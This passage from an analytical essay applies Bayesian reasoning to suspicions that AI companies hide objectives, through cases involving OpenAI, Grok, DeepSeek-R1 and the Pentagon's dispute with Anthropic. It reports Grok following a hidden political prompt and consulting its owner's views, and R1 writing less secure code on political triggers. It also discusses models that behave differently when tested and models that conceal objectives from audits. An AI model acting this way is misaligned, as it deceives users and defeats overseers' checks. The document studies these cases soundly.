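After a clean result from the better test, the outsider is at 2.2% and the sceptic at 30%. They applied the same likelihood ratio to different starting points, so neither has reasoned badly. More evidence would bring them closer together. The sceptic would need four clean results from the better test to fall below 5%, but 55 from the weak one. The tests would have to be independent, because a test that misses an objective once will probably miss it again. Someone who doubts the auditor's honesty will also assume that the test catches less than the auditor says, so they will change their mind less.

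### When finding nothing counts

The more likely a search was to find something if the suspicion were true, the more finding nothing counts against the suspicion. This is why a clean result from the 60% test matters and one from the 10% test hardly does. If nobody has looked, the lack of findings has a likelihood ratio of 1.

For example, anyone who reads a chatbot's genuine system prompt would almost certainly notice an instruction to favour the owner, so finding none nearly settles that the prompt doesn't contain one. Asking the chatbot whether it has a secret aim is a much weaker test, and a "no" should count about as much as the company's denial.

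Under Bayes' rule, if an alarm would raise a suspicion, a clean result must lower it. In the worked example, the outsider should give an alarm a probability of 7.75% and a clean result 92.25%. Weighted by those probabilities, the two possible later suspicions average 5%, which is where the outsider started. The same is true of any test, so nobody can reasonably expect to become more suspicious whatever the result.

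It is a mistake to treat an alarm as proof of a hidden objective and a clean result as proof that the company hid it well, because the possible results can't all raise the suspicion. Flawless results are occasionally suspicious, because cheats produce them more often than honest companies do. But then a slightly flawed result has to count in the company's favour.

### Reasonable and unreasonable resistance

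Some resistance to contrary evidence is consistent with Bayes' rule. Poth and Dolega explain why with an idea from the philosophy of science, that nobody can test a belief entirely on its own because a prediction comes from the belief together with background assumptions. If the prediction fails, the believer has to decide how much to doubt the belief and how much to doubt the assumptions.

In another illustrative example, someone is 90% sure that a company deliberately made its chatbot favour its owner. If the company did, they think there is an 80% chance that it used the system prompt, a 16% chance that it used training and a 4% chance that it used a filter. Their overall probabilities are therefore 72% for the prompt, 14.4% for training, 3.6% for a filter and 10% for the company's innocence. Then the genuine prompt leaks, and it contains no such instruction. This rules out the prompt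 explanation and leaves 28 percentage points, 18 of them on the company's guilt, so the suspicion should fall to 18/28, or about 64%.

Poth and Dolega give a general formula for cases like this, in which the evidence shows that a central belief *h* and an assumption *a* cannot both be true:

P(h | e) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Here *h* is the belief that the company rigged the chatbot, *a* is the assumption that it would have used the prompt, and *e* is the leak. Setting P(h) to 0.9 and P(a | h) to 0.8 gives 64% again.

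The believer's confidence that the company used training has risen from about 14% to 51%, while the suspicion as a whole has fallen from 90% to 64%. The rule requires this rise, though it may look to an observer like moving the goalposts. If a convincing study then rules out training, the filter is the only suspected method left, and the suspicion falls to about 26%. Someone who started at 5%, with the same views about the company's likely methods, would then be at about 0.2%.

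A believer may save a theory from a failed prediction by giving up one of its assumptions, but Poth and Dolega stress that confidence in the central belief must still drop each time. Self-insulation, the habit Napolitano objects to, amounts to revising the theory without losing any confidence. The believer is as sure after the third failed prediction as before the first, usually because they have found an explanation they had never considered. People do sometimes think of a real possibility late, but they should then ask how likely it would have seemed before the prediction failed.

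Poth and Dolega borrow the philosopher Michael Strevens's distinction between glorious and desperate rescues of a theory. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravitation predicted, astronomers kept the law and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. The rescue was glorious because it led them to discover Neptune. Poth and Dolega count Watergate as another glorious rescue, because the suspicion of a cover-up implied that there was more to find, and the Oval Office tapes confirmed it. They illustrate a desperate rescue with the theory that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. Faced with a photograph of Gates being vaccinated, a believer can say that Gates bribed the nurse to use salt water. But that means giving up the well-supported assumption that health workers are generally trustworthy to save a claim with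 hardly any support.

The weak point of this account is that its results depend heavily on the starting probabilities. Someone who begins 99.9% sure that the company rigged its chatbot will still be 99.5% sure after the prompt leaks, without breaking any rule of probability. Poth and Dolega reply that people should set their starting probabilities by a theory's track record. They admit that the difference between glorious and desperate rescues is a matter of degree, that it may become clear only in the long run, and that their analysis cannot settle a disputed case such as the CIA's alleged part in the US crack epidemic. A suspicion about a new AI model has very little track record, but an observer can immediately check whether the believer's confidence ever goes down.

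### Would someone have talked?

People often reply to conspiracy theories that someone would have talked by now. This is an argument from missing evidence, so its strength depends on how likely a leak would be if the theory were true. Grimes (2016) tried to calculate that likelihood in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*.

Grimes assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in any given year, whether deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If *N* people know, the chance that they all keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of a leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes then treated leaks as random events that arrive at this average rate. The probability *L* that the secret comes out within *t* years is then:

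L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. This formula is for a group that stays the same size. The original version for shrinking groups contained an error, which Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, put right.

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed:

- Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it.
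- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. Grimes counted 6,700 people and 25 years.
- The FBI's forensic laboratory produced misleading evidence for about six years after its managers learned of the problem. Grimes counted 500 people.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that. The rate was lowest for PRISM, at 4.09 leaks per million people per year, or about one person in 245,000, and highest for the FBI case, at about one in 4,100. Grimes used the lowest rate in the rest of the paper to be generous to conspiracy theorists.

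The next table applies the formula to two groups keeping a secret for five years, one of 2,000 insiders and one of 20. The last column uses Bayes' rule to show how five years without a leak should change a suspicion that started at 5%.

| Insiders | Leak rate per person per year | Chance of a leak within five years | Suspicion after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | lowest (1 in 245,000) | 4.0% | 4.8% |
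| 2,000 | highest (1 in 4,100) | 86% | 0.8% |
| 20 | lowest (1 in 245,000) | 0.04% | 5.0% |
| 20 | highest (1 in 4,100) | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Silence from 2,000 people is either nearly worthless or quite strong evidence, depending on which leak rate we assume, while silence from 20 people is almost no evidence at either rate.

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but counted a conspiracy as untenable once its chance of exposure passed just 5%. At the lowest leak rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would take more than 700 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The model predicts much faster exposure for enormous conspiracies. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known that the moon landings were fake, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in under four years.

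### Can the leak rate be trusted?

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated the leak rate only from exposed conspiracies, which leaves out any that stayed secret. Noordhof's appeal to known conspiracies has the same weakness, and nobody knows how large the resulting bias is. Grimes conceded that using only exposed cases might make his leak rate too high, but thought that the generous headcounts more than offset this.

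The headcounts, however, push the estimated leak rate down. Most of the NSA's staff probably knew nothing about PRISM, and if only 300 of them knew, the leak rate from that case would be 100 times higher. But Hagen points out that Grimes used the same kind of headcount to judge other theories, where it makes a conspiracy look much more likely to be exposed than it would be. Hagen guesses that a few hundred people, rather than 411,000, might have been in a position to reveal a faked moon landing. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) counted over two million telecommunications workers as necessary to hide a link between 5G and COVID-19. One error raises the estimated leak rate, another lowers it, and neither can be measured, so the figure of 4.09 in a million is little better than a guess.

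Hagen's best point is that leaks often fail to expose anything. Before Snowden, an AT&T technician named Mark Klein and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney had all revealed parts of the agency's surveillance, to little effect. Snowden had documents, and an accusation without them is weak evidence because cranks and people with grudges make accusations too. The public may reasonably ignore such an accusation even when it is true, so five years without an accepted exposure is even weaker evidence of innocence than the formula suggests.

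Hagen is less convincing about Tuskegee. Hagen says that the secret lasted 40 years rather than 25, because the researchers deceived the men from the start in 1932, and that this case alone proves Grimes wrong. The longer period is surely right, but using it only lowers the leak rate estimated from that case from about 4.2 to 2.6 per million. One long-lived secret also proves very little about how long secrets usually last. Under Grimes's own formula, at the lowest leak rate, 6,700 people have about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years.

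### A small group in one company

The argument that someone would have talked is weakest when a secret needs only a few people, as a hidden instruction or a secret loyalty might. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calculates from Grimes's formula that a conspiracy of 100 people would have only about a 4% chance of exposure after a century, and that the chance would take about 7,327 years to reach 95%.

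Keeley would reply that someone who believes in a small plot must keep enlarging it to include the investigators who found nothing. Ross answers that conspirators can fool investigators instead of recruiting them. Fooling them is especially easy when outsiders rarely see the important records, as with an AI company's private model.

The leak rate in an AI company could be far higher than any of Grimes's estimates. Five years of silence from 20 people would halve the odds that they are hiding something only if each of them had about a 0.74% chance, or one in 135, of exposing the secret in any given year. That is 30 times Grimes's highest estimate. Such a rate is conceivable for engineers who change jobs often and may come to dislike what they have done, but it is too high for people chosen for their loyalty or with a lot of money at stake. Even at that rate, a suspicion of 5% would fall only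 to about 2.6%. If the model had been released only six months ago, the silence would lower the suspicion much less.

The argument is stronger against the theory that all the laboratories are jointly hiding a conscious machine, because many more people would have to keep quiet. But, as Ross points out, it still does not answer the evidence that believers put forward. In Bayes' rule, silence is one likelihood ratio among several. An authentic internal message that was 50 times more likely to exist in a guilty company than in an innocent one would raise a suspicion of 5% to about 72%, and the silence of 20 colleagues would barely lower it.

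The silence is not a sign of guilt either. Fear might keep staff at a guilty company quiet, but staff at an innocent company would also be quiet because they have nothing to leak.

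## What have past cases of concealment by AI companies shown?

A few cases of concealment, or suspected concealment, at AI companies are well documented, though it is much less certain how far anyone intended what happened. OpenAI used its exit paperwork to keep former staff quiet, and a lawsuit later exposed its founders' private notes. xAI's chatbot Grok began talking about South Africa unprompted, and a later version looked up its owner's opinions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote worse code when prompts mentioned certain names.

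### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also forbade them to admit that it existed, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. In its exit papers, OpenAI threatened the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign, meaning the stake in the company they had already earned. Technology start-ups often offer equity to make up for lower salaries, and it can end up worth millions. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called such a threat "egregious and unusual", and according to Gizmodo some people had only a week to decide.

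Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within days. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

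The documents made these apologies harder to accept. Departing staff with vested equity were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep it, according to a letter that the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox. Kwon had signed that letter. Altman had signed the April 2023 papers that set up the company holding OpenAI's equity and gave it broad powers to take equity back.

The suspicion that OpenAI was using its former employees' own equity to keep them quiet proved true. Somebody drafted those terms on purpose, but later executives may have inherited the wording without thinking about it, which is roughly what Altman and Kwon said. Altman's signature is weak evidence that he noticed the clause, because chief executives sign many papers that lawyers draft. Kwon's signature is stronger evidence that he knew, because the letter he signed stated the demand in one plain sentence.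 According to Fortune (2025), a former employee, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he had known. That is an insider's word against Altman's, so it doesn't settle whether Altman knew.

The case also weakens the argument that someone would have talked if there were something to hide. The provision lasted about five years, and the papers barred signers from mentioning it. During that time, the silence of former OpenAI staff was very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

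OpenAI changed course in public only after Vox published its story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company released most former employees from the non-disparagement promise and told them that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. By Kwon's account, the company had by then known about the problem for about a month. That may not be long for rewriting contracts, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have acted without the publicity.

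### The founders' notes in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He left in 2018 and founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. From 2024 he fought OpenAI in court, claiming that Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a money-making business without telling him. His suspicion was about their motives, and private papers are about the best evidence of motives. The lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over some, including Brockman's journal.

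The most damaging entry dates from November 2017. The founders doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and were considering a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public mission. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

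OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer passages beside the extracts in Musk's court filing. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to leave for a time. OpenAI says the two never agreed because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and later start a for-profit without him. If so, the line about a lie explains why Brockman would not make a promise, and its wording is consistent with that.

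The longer text also corrects the filing's portrayal of Musk as insisting that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. According to notes of a September 2017 call, he asked how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI had already said in 2024 that he and the other founders agreed they needed a for-profit company.

But some of the added context hurts OpenAI. The same entry contains the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out", and the company concedes that it privately considered removing Musk from the board. OpenAI's version also leaves out some text, marked with dots. A September 2017 email is awkward for OpenAI too. In it, Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's link to the company, told him that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose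 Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that the judge cited both this email and Brockman's later note when she let the fraud claim go to trial. OpenAI responds that Musk and his staff knew the founders preferred a for-profit. According to AIChief, Brockman testified at the trial that nobody should have had absolute control over OpenAI.

The notes establish that Brockman and Sutskever wanted a for-profit company, that they wanted Musk out, and that Brockman worried about being honest with him, but not that anyone lied to Musk. Lawyers who can search someone's private writing will usually find a few terrible sentences, even in an honest company, so a short extract should change an outsider's mind less than it seems to on first reading. The whole entry is much better evidence than either side's selection from it.

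Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was also cautious when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before the trial. She called emails between the founders "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She thought it was a toss-up whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, and noted evidence that he himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

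The trial did not settle whether the founders had deceived Musk, because the verdict form covered only the time limits for suing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. OpenAI had argued that any harm to him happened before certain dates in 2021 and 2022, which The American Bazaar lists for each claim. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day.

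Musk said that he would appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult because the lateness of his claims was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). In November 2026 OpenAI's website still described the case as a victory, won after a jury had weighed all the evidence for weeks, and added that the court had affirmed the verdict. OpenAI presumably meant the trial judge's decision, since the page does not mention an appeal. The jury made no finding on whether the founders had deceived Musk, though a reader could easily conclude from OpenAI's description that it had cleared them of this.

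### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on Musk's social network X, began posting about a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. Musk, who was born there, had made similar claims, so it was natural to suspect him of ordering the posts. xAI soon announced that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. According to the company's statement, which IT-Online reprints, the change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic and broke xAI's internal policies.

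Grok's prompt contained an undisclosed political instruction, which is what people suspect of AI companies. xAI did not name the person responsible, and it is unclear who wanted the instruction there. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt bypassed the company's review process. It also mentions an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed that on an unauthorised change as well.

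The sentence in the prompt would be the same whether an employee acted alone, followed a superior's private instruction, or added it unasked in the hope of pleasing the owner. Only messages, approval records or testimony could show which happened, and the company holds the records.

A chatbot that keeps changing the subject to South Africa is bound to attract attention, which is slight evidence against a plan. The February incident makes xAI's explanation a little harder to believe, since both edits suited Musk's known opinions. But a company with weak controls and some eager staff would also have more than one such incident. xAI could have published the record of the edit with the employee's name removed, but chose not to. That is also weak evidence against its explanation, because companies often keep disciplinary matters private.

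xAI promised stricter checks on prompt changes, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The Decoder (2025) reports that it did post the prompts. That makes it harder to repeat the May incident unnoticed, provided that the published prompt is the one in use.

Publishing prompts would not necessarily have revealed what users noticed in July, that a new version, Grok 4, was consulting Musk's views on some political questions. xAI called the behavior unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. This is plausible, because a model can learn from its training text that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. When a user asks for its opinion, the most likely continuation may be to find out what its maker thinks and repeat that. If so, the behavior could occur without any instruction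 in the published prompts to consult Musk.

xAI had not told users that answers they thought were independent were sometimes based on its owner's opinions. This comes close to a hidden objective, but a secret loyalty has to be deliberate, and no public evidence shows that anyone intended this behavior.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the insecure code

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Researchers soon tested it for political bias, mostly by asking political questions. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, looked for bias in ordinary computer code, where politics should make no difference.

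The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and varied only the system prompt. The plain version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, such as a bank or an industrial control system, or a political detail, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement that China has banned. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers sent each task with each of the 121 prompts five times, collecting 30,250 answers from each model they tested. Another language model rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. It was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code when checked against a person's ratings of 85 answers.

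R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about eight percentage points. Mentioning the Uyghurs or the Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed.

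In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web app and included several of the sensitive terms in the request. R1 produced a working site about the Uyghurs with a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the experiment several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

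The Tibet figure deserves some caution because it seems to be the highest of many. Each of the 121 versions of the prompt produced 250 answers, and if the true rate had been 19% for all of them, chance alone would probably have pushed the highest to about 25%. The pattern is more convincing than any single number because the rises were concentrated on terms the Chinese government considers sensitive. Mistakes by the automatic judge could have created that pattern only if those terms also affected its judgments.

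CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model directly, without DeepSeek's app. This rules out a filter or an undisclosed system prompt, so the cause must be in the weights. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some of the refused cases, that reasoning described the Falun Gong as a sensitive group but still included a detailed plan for the code, and the answer that followed was a one-sentence refusal.

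The refusals may well be deliberate. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity, so DeepSeek had a legal reason to train its model to avoid certain groups. The insecure code was probably unintentional. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to be sure, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training has broad, unintended effects. If training linked "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with bad things, those words may make the model behave worse in general, including by writing worse code.

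Sabotage also fits the numbers badly. R1 often writes vulnerable code anyway, and someone who wanted to attack Tibetan industry would gain little from a modest rise in random mistakes. A saboteur would more likely plant one particular flaw and know how to exploit it. A very patient one might prefer random mistakes because they are so easy to deny, but nothing in the study suggests this. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, would also have got more attention by alleging sabotage, so the fact that it didn't is some evidence against it.

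Press coverage was less careful. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* cited the numbers as evidence of how far DeepSeek "is designed to suppress politically sensitive inputs". That may be fair about the refusals, but "injects" suggests that someone added the bugs deliberately, and CrowdStrike found no evidence of that. The article includes no reply from DeepSeek.

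### Telling an order from an accident

If a chatbot favours its owner, the managers may have ordered it, an employee may have acted without permission, training may have had a side effect, or someone may have made a mistake. Investigators should expect different evidence in each case.

| Where to look | Managers' order | Employee's own act | Side effect of training | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
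| Instructions | Someone senior asked for the behaviour or approved it | A prompt asks for it, but the change skipped review | No instruction asks for it | An instruction exists, but its author meant something else |
| Training records | Data or scoring rules reward the behaviour itself | Data that nobody approved rewards it | The rules reward something else that could lead to it | Faulty data or a bug |
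| Timing | It appears when it is useful, or stops during tests | It starts and ends with one person's edit | It arrives with a newly trained model | It starts with an update and disturbs unrelated answers |
| Matched names | The owner does better than similar people | The employee's favourite does better | Names with similar associations get similar treatment | Nobody consistently does better |

A model's instructions are the quickest evidence to check, and in the May incident they immediately explained Grok's behaviour. They were less useful for establishing responsibility, which depends on who approved the edit. OpenAI's exit papers clearly set out what the company required, and the only dispute is over which executives had noticed the demand.

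When the cause of a model's behavior is in its weights, the training records are the most important evidence. DeepSeek's records could show whether its staff rewarded the model for refusing to discuss the Falun Gong, for writing insecure code when a prompt mentioned the group, or for neither. The public cannot see these records, but Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so officials may know more than any outside researcher.

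Selective timing can be strong evidence of intention. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when the software detected an official test, and an unintended side effect would be unlikely to coincide so closely with testing. The inference is weaker for language models because they can sometimes detect tests and may learn to behave differently during them without anyone having planned it. Timing is easier to interpret when a change in behaviour coincides with a known edit, as in May, or with an event such as an election.

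Outsiders who can use the model can run tests with matched names, keeping a request the same and swapping only the name for that of a person or group with similar fame and reputation. A test of Grok 4 might compare how often it looked up Musk's views with how often it looked up those of other outspoken billionaires. The testers could then tell the model that a different company had built it. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok should look up Musk's views less often and start looking up those of the other company's owner. If someone trained Grok to be loyal to Musk himself, it should keep looking up his views. This test is imperfect because a model may disregard what testers tell it about its origins.

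One of CrowdStrike's prompts described the customer as "run by the Islamic State", a group that nearly everyone condemns. If R1 wrote code as bad for the Islamic State as for Tibetans or Uyghurs, a general association with condemned groups would explain the results better than a special hostility towards Tibetans or Uyghurs. CrowdStrike's article gives no separate figure for the Islamic State prompt.

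The test can show that the favouritism is real and who benefits from it. Even with a clear result, investigators still need records or testimony to show that somebody intended it, because a model can learn to favour its owner from its training text.

### Why these cases cannot supply a base rate

A list of known scandals can't provide the starting odds that Bayes' rule needs. Four famous cases don't show how many times companies had the chance to hide something and didn't, or how many concealments never came out.

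Four known concealments don't show how often AI companies hide something important, because nobody knows how many chances the companies have had to do so or what share of concealments comes to light. If they have made 400 decisions in which they might have hidden something important, and one concealment in ten comes to light, four known cases would imply 40 in total, a rate of 10%. If they have made 4,000 such decisions and half of all concealments come to light, the same four would imply eight in total, a rate of 0.2%.

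Counting four cases of concealment is also generous. OpenAI's exit agreements are the only clear case of a company deliberately using secrecy for its own benefit, and that secrecy was in contracts, not in a model. The court did not resolve the dispute about the founders' honesty. The May edit to Grok was deliberate, but xAI says it was not the company's decision. DeepSeek's insecure code was probably an accident.

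Some companies were also more likely to get caught than others. CrowdStrike could examine R1 because DeepSeek had released the weights, and Grok's misbehavior appeared in public posts. OpenAI had fallen out with Elon Musk, a co-founder who could pay for years of litigation. A company that keeps its weights and conversations private and is on good terms with its founders might hide more than any of these companies without appearing among the known cases.

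Past cases of concealment are more useful for judging a similar suspicion about the same company than for judging a different kind of suspicion. If someone reports that OpenAI has again put unusual terms in its exit papers, the company's history makes the report easier to believe. That history is much weaker evidence about whether one of OpenAI's models has a secret loyalty. To estimate how common hidden objectives are, researchers would have to choose models before knowing of any problems with them, search each one equally hard, and publish all the results, including those for models in which they found nothing.

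## Did the Pentagon have grounds to suspect Anthropic?

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Officials said the company might disable or secretly alter its AI model, Claude, while the armed forces were relying on it. Anthropic sued, so the officials had to defend their suspicion in court. One federal court rejected their suspicion, but another upheld the decision based on it.

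### A contract and two refusals

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) include no sign of suspicion in that period. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the machine itself could pick a target and fire.

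In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

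On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

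The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label on social media, writing that the company's "true objective" was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute.

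Hegseth followed up with formal designations under two laws on 3 March. Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March, because one of the laws requires all challenges to go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit judges were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The Pentagon reviewed its decision and stood by it in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

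### The Michael memorandum

Judge Lin found that the whole rationale for the designation she was reviewing came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The memorandum was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology", or change how the model behaved "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" (concealed ways into a system).

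Shutdown, alteration and drift concern Anthropic's power over a model after delivery, whereas a hidden bias could be in the weights from the start. The word "hostile" is a claim about motive. These suspicions need different evidence, but the memorandum does not distinguish between them.

Michael's grounds for calling Anthropic hostile were its contract terms, its statements to the press and two incidents. He said that in the first incident, Anthropic demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he meant a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Anthropic proposed this openly, as a way of loosening its own rule, so it is poor evidence of a secret plan, though a commander might reasonably hate the arrangement.

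In the second incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic took no action to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

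### Could Anthropic reach a deployed model?

Anthropic answered the memorandum with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They described how a Claude model gets into a Pentagon system:

1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a contractor.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate its intended work, and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
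3. If the model passes, the Pentagon installs it. From then on the model is static, meaning that its weights do not change. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what anyone types into it.
4. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests. The Pentagon decides when to install it.

Claude Gov includes a program that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so it cannot use them to watch users, and the program cannot interfere with the model. The two red lines were only terms in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

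All this came from Anthropic, and an accused company's denial is normally weak evidence. This one was much stronger because the government could check it. The Pentagon and its contractors run the systems in question, and government lawyers had a strong incentive to embarrass Anthropic with any record of remote access. They produced none and did not dispute Anthropic's account. Suppose, for illustration, that if Anthropic did have access, there was a 90% chance that they would have found and produced evidence of it. Their failure to do so would then lower a suspicion of 5% to about 0.5%.

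The argument also answers the concern about drift, since a static model does not learn from new data. It is a much weaker answer to the concern about hidden biases. Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic. That was enough to decide a lawsuit in which the government had to justify its actions, but it doesn't show that the tests would catch such a vulnerability, and a model trained to conceal an objective might pass them.

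### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

The government soon stopped arguing that Anthropic held a kill switch. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risks of new versions. By the summer, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliver an updated model that it had "poisoned", and wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". Public descriptions of the dispute changed more slowly, and in May Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) still described the Pentagon as fearing that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time".

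Judge Lin treated these shifting justifications as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. That is a little harsh on this point, because unapproved changes by the vendor had been a secondary worry in Michael's memorandum from the beginning. A believer can also legitimately drop a refuted version of a suspicion and keep another, as long as the new version makes a prediction and the believer becomes less confident overall.

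The new version could be tested, because if Anthropic had tampered with its models, a search of the ones already installed might find traces. Michael said that the Pentagon was auditing its Anthropic software for "malicious or unintended" intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any. There is little sign that this made the government less confident. It reaffirmed the designation in June, although it had lost its most alarming allegation and reported no finding in support of the other.

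Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model whatever its contract said. Judge Lin pointed out that, if so, Anthropic could not have removed the danger by signing, which was what Hegseth had demanded. A suspicion of this kind becomes self-insulated unless those who hold it can name some other evidence, such as a particular test result, that would reassure them.

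### What was left was trust

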